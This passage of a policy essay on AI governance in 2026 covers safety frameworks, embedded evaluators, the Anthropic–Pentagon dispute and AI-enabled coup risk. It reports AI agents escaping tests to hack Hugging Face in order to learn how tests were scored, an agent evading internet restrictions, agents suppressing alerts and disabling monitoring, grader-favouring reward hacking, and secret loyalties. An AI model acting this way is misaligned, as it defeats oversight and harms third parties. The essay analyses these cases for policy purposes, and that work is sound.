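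The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did, since the company delayed some internal work and released a more limited model to the public. But Astra still went on the market despite receiving the framework's highest danger rating. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough. Refusing hackers' requests also does not prevent an agent from hacking on its own during a test.

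### A promise to pause that depends on competitors

The basic rule of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is that the company must add safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. From the first version in 2023, Anthropic also promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready in time.

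Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the new version, Anthropic promised instead to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish plans for its safety work. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it allows such changes.

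The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may be overtaken, which is Aschenbrenner's worry about an American pause applied to companies. Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first announce the relaxation and check that it would not add meaningfully to the overall risk.

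Anthropic's new policy gives it no duty to pause unless it has a comfortable lead over its competitors, including American ones. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It would have no duty to pause because OpenAI is so close, and OpenAI would have none under the same policy because it is behind. Both companies could then train at full speed despite the comfortable American lead over China. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, competition between American companies would use up the time that was supposed to make an American lead safer.

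A promise to pause if competitors also pause would work much better than a promise to pause if significantly ahead of them. Two companies that had both made the first promise could satisfy each other's condition, but only one company at a time can be significantly ahead of all the others.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its agents were probably responsible.

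METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Two layers of protection therefore failed, because the isolation did not hold and the people running the test did not stop the unauthorised communication in time.

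California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. He alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, and that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested these allegations, and the count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the other 79 incidents were.

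Other disclosures followed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website. OpenAI's agents had gained access to a Medicare portal, and the company delayed telling the Australian government. The delay may be more worrying than the access, because a government can't check for damage or protect its citizens' records until it knows about the breach.

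Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. According to the Anadolu Agency, harmful software from one of these models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

OpenAI's spokesman complained that California had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a good defence in court, but it weakens the idea that American developers are careful enough on their own. Break-ins at several companies within a few months suggest that the problem lies in common industry practice, so better staff at one company would not fix it.

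The damage so far has been modest for events of this kind, but that may change. In September, Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### What the companies held back

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic held back a fair amount of work, including some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts succeed.

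| When (2026) | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for models it would release, for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident in new safeguards |
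| Late September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |

These measures cost the companies money, and no regulator ordered them. They also show that a government could require a two-week pause after a serious incident without giving up much of the US lead over China. Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training.

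It is harder to say whether the pauses show that the companies can govern themselves. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that they can. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the model's planned release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company found the problem and acted on it before customers had the model, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

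The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they came after other organisations had been attacked. They also didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the much wider pause.

Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, and companies in safer industries do it too, but a company that waits for visible harm is relying on small accidents to come before big ones. That has been true so far with hacking, but it may not be true of a model that deceives its developers well, since the first clear sign could come when the model is already too capable to stop. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a single case, and OpenAI made that decision while federal investigators, senators and journalists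 were watching it closely. No one knows whether it would do the same under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to release something better.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The break-ins also changed what Amodei, one of the main advocates of an American lead, was asking for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research itself and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He did not ask anyone to stop training altogether.

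He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

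Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it came from agents in an internal test.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. These aims are hard to combine with an eight-month lead. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would be gone after 16 months, and the Americans would have gained only eight extra months. The lead would last longer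 if Chinese developers depended on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding models against theft and stopping competitors from training their models on the output of American ones.

His second step also needs the federal government's help. The Indian Express quotes his admission that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, even if their motives are good. A company is free to slow down alone, but its competitors could then take advantage. Slowing down together would prevent that, but may require government permission. So the companies can't simply make up for an absent government by cooperating.

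Some critics don't want the companies to lead at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. An industry-wide slowdown could benefit the company in front. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

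In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and writes that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He presents voluntary action as something to do while laws are being written, a more modest claim than some defenders of deregulation make for it.

He also explains how he thinks good practice spreads, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

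Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter's author, likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy behind it. He argues that Anthropic has to build the most advanced AI it can to have this influence, which pushes its competitors to go faster. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits Amodei's account, though OpenAI's actions two months later fit it less well.

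### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly received finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, itself an outside tester, explains why that is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that a company uses only internally. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Much also depends on things a model's answers can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents.

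Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started work, on terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can object to them in public. These terms leave METR freer to publish than the companies had first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

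OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, each with its own subject.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or model design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
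| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

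An invented case shows how much the terms matter. An engineer notices that some agents have reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test and mentions it in an internal chat. At Anthropic, a METR employee with the same access as a risk assessment team might well see the message or hear about it, and METR could publish what it found.

Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI can't read the company's internal chat. If an engineer who wasn't on OpenAI's list of approved staff went to someone from Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo could then publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so publicly, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Such a statement would give readers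 some warning that a report is incomplete, but it wouldn't tell them what is missing.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that most of the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

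In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects and thinks OpenAI chose good people. But he notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, but its agreed project doesn't include that. Transluce may come closer to checking OpenAI's practices in early 2027, when the two plan a second assessment covering how test results affect decisions to release a model.

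By early December Anthropic had carried out most of its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had carried out a much smaller version of its own pledge, but the work had only just started. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. An evaluator's main power is to publish its findings, and a company can still release a model that an evaluator has criticised.

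### Whether evaluators can be independent

METR's earlier work is a reason to take its judgement seriously. In February and March 2026 it studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

METR has also criticised Anthropic, the company that now works with it most closely. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of letting AI do AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility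 that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. The review was useful, but it found weak reasoning at the company with the highest grade in the AI Safety Index.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards.

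Money is a harder problem. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it model access and usage credits. A nonprofit can do a few reviews a year on those terms, but it is less clear who would pay for permanent teams at every frontier company. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Goodfire is a commercial business, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but a company that might be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Even the most independent evaluators depend on companies to invite them.

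Staff need to be able to talk to evaluators without fear. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this, and quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the effect on other employees could be the same either way. California's whistleblower protection may not help them much, since it covers reports to officials and superiors rather than to a nonprofit.

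### What the companies publish, and what it costs them

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of research that reflects badly on their own products. In one joint project, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader seems to prefer over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for. Another project showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. This research is useful to every developer, including Chinese ones, and makes a loss of control over AI less likely whichever country leads.

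Companies' safety disclosures also give plaintiffs evidence to use against them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how Bonta's complaint uses two of OpenAI's own disclosures. One was that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The other was a research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta argues that these disclosures show OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

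Disclosing a problem should not free a company from responsibility for it. But if only the companies that look for problems and publish them get sued, the others will look less hard. Voluntary disclosure works best when it does the company little harm, and it has become damaging for OpenAI. A legal duty on all developers to report such findings would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet, because silence would then carry its own risk.

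### The least careful company

Even very good safety work at Anthropic would not make an American lead safe if another American company with a similar model were reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth has a 10% chance. Even if the first four reduced their risk to zero, the chance of a catastrophe that year would still be 10%.

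| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The four careful companies halve their risk | 11.8% |
| The careless company halves its risk | 8.7% |

Getting one careless company to halve its risk reduces total risk almost three times as much as getting four careful companies to halve theirs. But praise, recruitment and voluntary pledges mostly influence companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

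Among the major American developers, xAI appears to have the weakest documented safety work. It received a failing overall grade in the AI Safety Index and was not among the four companies in METR's study of agents used inside developers. However, it has given METR access for other evaluations and has signed the White House Accord, a promise that carries no penalties.

The incidents of 2026 complicate this ranking. The most detailed accounts of break-ins came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades. Both companies had some of the most capable models, and both looked for incidents and disclosed them. A company with poor monitoring might have had just as many without noticing, so a lack of reported incidents at a less open company is weak evidence that it is safe.

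The AI Safety Index grades suggest that company practice supports the case for an American lead mainly when Anthropic or OpenAI is in front. But nothing in the companies' frameworks or pledges keeps those two ahead. When careful companies slow down, as Amodei wants, less careful ones catch up unless they have to slow down too, and at present only governments could make them.

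## Limits on the American government's own use of AI

A government strong enough to make a careless AI company slow down could also turn that company's systems on its own citizens. AI could help someone abuse power in the United States by three main routes:

- officials use it against citizens or political rivals;
- insiders at an AI company use their own systems to seize control;
- the government forces companies to serve its purposes by threatening those that refuse.

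Deregulation can make one of these dangers less likely and another more likely, so the number of rules is a poor guide to the overall risk.

### How AI could make a coup easier

A would-be dictator needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey him, officials have to process his orders, and any of them can refuse or talk to a reporter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three mechanisms:

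1. A leader replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, so he no longer needs the consent of people who might refuse.
2. Someone builds a secret loyalty into systems that appear to work normally. If those systems then help to design their successors, they can pass the loyalty on, and it may eventually reach the army.
3. A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

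To see why the first mechanism matters, suppose everyone who takes part in an illegal operation has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. With 100 participants, exposure is almost certain (99.4%). If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance falls to 40%. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent. One refusal can encourage others, which makes a large human staff an even better safeguard.

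Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want outsiders to check systems for secret loyalties, and they want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems so that nobody has a monopoly.

### What deregulation changes

Rules for AI companies have little direct effect on how officials use AI. Rules for federal agencies matter more, and the Trump administration has kept some of them. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. But it lets agencies waive these requirements and exempts national security systems, where a coup would be most likely to start.

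Light regulation of companies could make a private seizure of power harder by leaving several developers in business, but a lack of outside checks would make a model's secret loyalty harder to find. For a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The aim was fairly harmless and the teams knew something was wrong, so a well-hidden loyalty to a real person could be much harder to detect.

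State laws would only partly help. California requires large developers to address the risk of a model evading human oversight, but a model that secretly served the chief executive might not be evading its developer.

Government pressure on companies is easiest when officials govern case by case, as they did with the June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

Safety precautions can also concentrate power. Keeping the best hacking models away from the public makes sense, but it means only the developer, the security agencies and a few chosen partners can use their full abilities. That is close to the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, so it needs independent oversight.

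### Anthropic's two limits

The best evidence about government pressure comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of Defense allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, because it couldn't see what the department typed into Claude or shut the model down. The department still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement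 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

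Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

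Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media, told every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the changeover. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, before Hegseth signed a formal determination.

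The department made its formal case in a four-page memorandum by its technology chief, Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company's behaviour had become "increasingly hostile". He also claimed that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. According to his later declaration, this referred to Anthropic's suggestion that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Military planners would have reason to dislike such an arrangement.

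Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Dario Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was talking to Anthropic about working together on its new model, Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. By then the government had backed away from its assertion that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

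On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how that law's broader wording helped the government.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
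| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted over a contract, not over speech |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalties | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won | The exclusion stands |

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" matters well beyond Anthropic. The majority held that a developer manipulates a model by training it not to perform certain tasks. But training AI to refuse illegal orders is one of the main protections against an AI-enabled coup, and under this ruling a defence secretary could treat it as grounds for excluding the company that did the training. He would still have to make the law's other findings, such as that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority gave him wide latitude on that too. National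 Law Review adds that the ruling could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

The Pentagon does have a good argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control of lawful military uses of technology that the armed forces depend on. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and anyone who worries about company insiders seizing power should not want them to control the army's software.

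This is a strong reason to let the department choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a poor reason to order defence contractors to stop all unrelated business with Anthropic. A company is free to decline a contract only if it loses little more than the contract by refusing. Congress could settle much of the original dispute by banning AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, because "all lawful uses" would then exclude such surveillance.

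On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request still appeared to be pending in early December. Meanwhile, contractors who use Claude in government work face legal risk despite Anthropic's win in California (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

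### The order on "woke AI"

The government also uses its purchasing power to influence the output of language models. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. Ideologically neutral models must not favour what the order calls dogmas, and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. If a company breaks these terms and loses its contract, the agency can charge it the cost of removing the model.

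Much of the order is reasonable. A government shouldn't buy a model that distorts history, and the order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model, specifications and test results. Read literally, the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements would also prohibit a model secretly loyal to a president.

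But the president's officials decide what counts as neutral. Developers usually train one underlying model for many customers, so a company that fears losing federal contracts may change it for all of them. This gives the government much less influence than China has through its political tests for chatbots, because an American company can ignore the order by giving up federal sales. Companies are less free to do that if officials punish them in other ways, as they did with Anthropic.

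### Federal surveillance with AI

Federal agencies already use AI to watch and identify people, mostly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by their faces. According to documents obtained by the news site 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and the government can keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

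The State Department has used AI to search for political opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department's "Catch and Revoke" programme used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. That September a federal judge in Boston found that the administration's wider campaign to arrest and deport noncitizens over pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

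These programmes are narrower than the mass surveillance at issue in Anthropic's dispute, and there is no public evidence that the Defense Department has used Claude for that purpose. But they make the worry about existing law more concrete. Agencies can buy a lot of personal data without a warrant. They used to lack the staff to read most of it, but with AI they can read all of it, so a practice that did little harm when officials could examine a few hundred people might become oppressive when they can examine everyone.

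China has gone much further. In Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. Police questioned many of those people and sent some to detention camps. No court or newspaper in China could challenge the programme. American surveillance has attracted lawsuits, leaks and press investigations. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress have also signalled that they will examine federal agencies' AI surveillance tools.

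### How democratic the two countries are

Two well-known indices measure this difference. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts to rate each country on hundreds of questions and combines their answers with a statistical model. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and judicial and legislative limits on the executive. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries from 0 to 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Both published their latest figures, covering 2025, in early 2026.

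| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | 0.57, down from 0.75 a year earlier | About 0.04 |
| V-Dem's category | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy |
| Freedom House score | 81, down from 84 | 9 |
| Freedom House's category | Free | Not free |

Both measures show a large gap and a decline in the United States, but they differ on the size of the decline. The US score on V-Dem's index fell by about a quarter in one year, and V-Dem no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy. Freedom House lowered the US score by three points. V-Dem's index gives more weight to limits on the executive, which is probably one reason for the difference. Those limits also matter most for preventing abuse of AI.

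Critics of V-Dem say that its results depend too much on the opinions of experts, who may have become more pessimistic or may dislike a particular president. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures worldwide, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a general decline in democracy. V-Dem's researchers replied that these measures do not capture subtler changes. Freedom House has long received much of its funding from the US government, and critics have accused it of favouring American allies, though that bias would not explain a lower American score.

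Expert bias could explain some of the American decline, but it is unlikely to explain the gap with China. Still, neither measure was designed to predict how a country's institutions would cope if its government could replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI.

### Whether American limits would hold

The Anthropic dispute offers evidence both for trusting American institutions and for distrusting them. Anthropic refused a military demand, criticised the government in public, sued and won in one court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also did well commercially, and its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time of the September ruling.

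A Chinese company could not expect any of this. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. He did not sue, and he largely disappeared from public view.

But some of the restraints that should have protected Anthropic did not work well. Federal agencies cut off Claude because of a social media post, and the government's public record shows little sign that officials asked whether the order was legal. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. A government that used AI to seize power would very likely claim an emergency too, and judges who defer for six months could be too late to stop it.

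Competition among AI companies limits what any one of them can do, but it also makes it easier for officials to get around a company that refuses a demand. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Competing developers would block an abusive government only if most of them refused the same demand, or if a law forbade all of them to meet it.

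Much therefore depends on the kind of lead America has. With a lead of about eight months, spread over several companies, an American president would still need the cooperation of many people and would face courts, reporters, state governments and rival AI systems, so he would be much more constrained than Xi Jinping. If one federal project had the world's only superintelligence and used it to run the army, most of those limits would depend on how that system was built and who could inspect it. For the people living under him, an American autocrat might then differ little from a Chinese one.

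Foreigners have less protection than Americans. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and its contract allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The US Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection, and they can't vote in American elections. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, so even strong American institutions would protect most of the world from abuse less well than they would protect Americans. Allied governments and foreign competitors could provide some of the missing restraint, but an overwhelming American lead in AI would weaken that restraint too.

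## Whether elections, courts and states can correct policy in time

People who think American AI leadership is safer can accept most of the criticism of the Trump administration's AI policy and still defend their view. Voters can elect a different government, which can restore the safety rules, so one administration's record would be weak evidence about how safe a lasting American lead would be. This argument depends on reversibility, the capacity of a political system to undo a bad policy before its harm becomes permanent.

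A correction has four steps, and all of them have to be finished in time:

1. People notice that the policy is failing.
2. They win over or replace someone with the power to change it.
3. Officials agree on a new rule.
4. The rule takes effect and companies have to follow it.

A democracy could do the first step very well and still correct policy too slowly. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good test of this because they came less than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

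### What the midterms changed

Democrats took both houses of Congress from the Republicans in the election. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. At least five of the Senate seats that changed hands were in states Trump had won by more than ten points in 2024, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026).

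AI's effect on the result is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's demand for electricity may have no opinion on testing models for dangerous abilities. Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result mainly to the war with Iran and the cost of living. Voters would probably have punished the president's party even without the AI incidents. But they do seem to want stricter rules. In an October survey cited in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 66% of registered voters favoured more regulation of AI.

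The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and it will probably affect AI companies first through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could ignore that request because it came from the minority party, but from January those leaders can issue subpoenas.

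Several Democrats are also planning legislation. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers during a test, the company could sue the developer for the cost of repairs.

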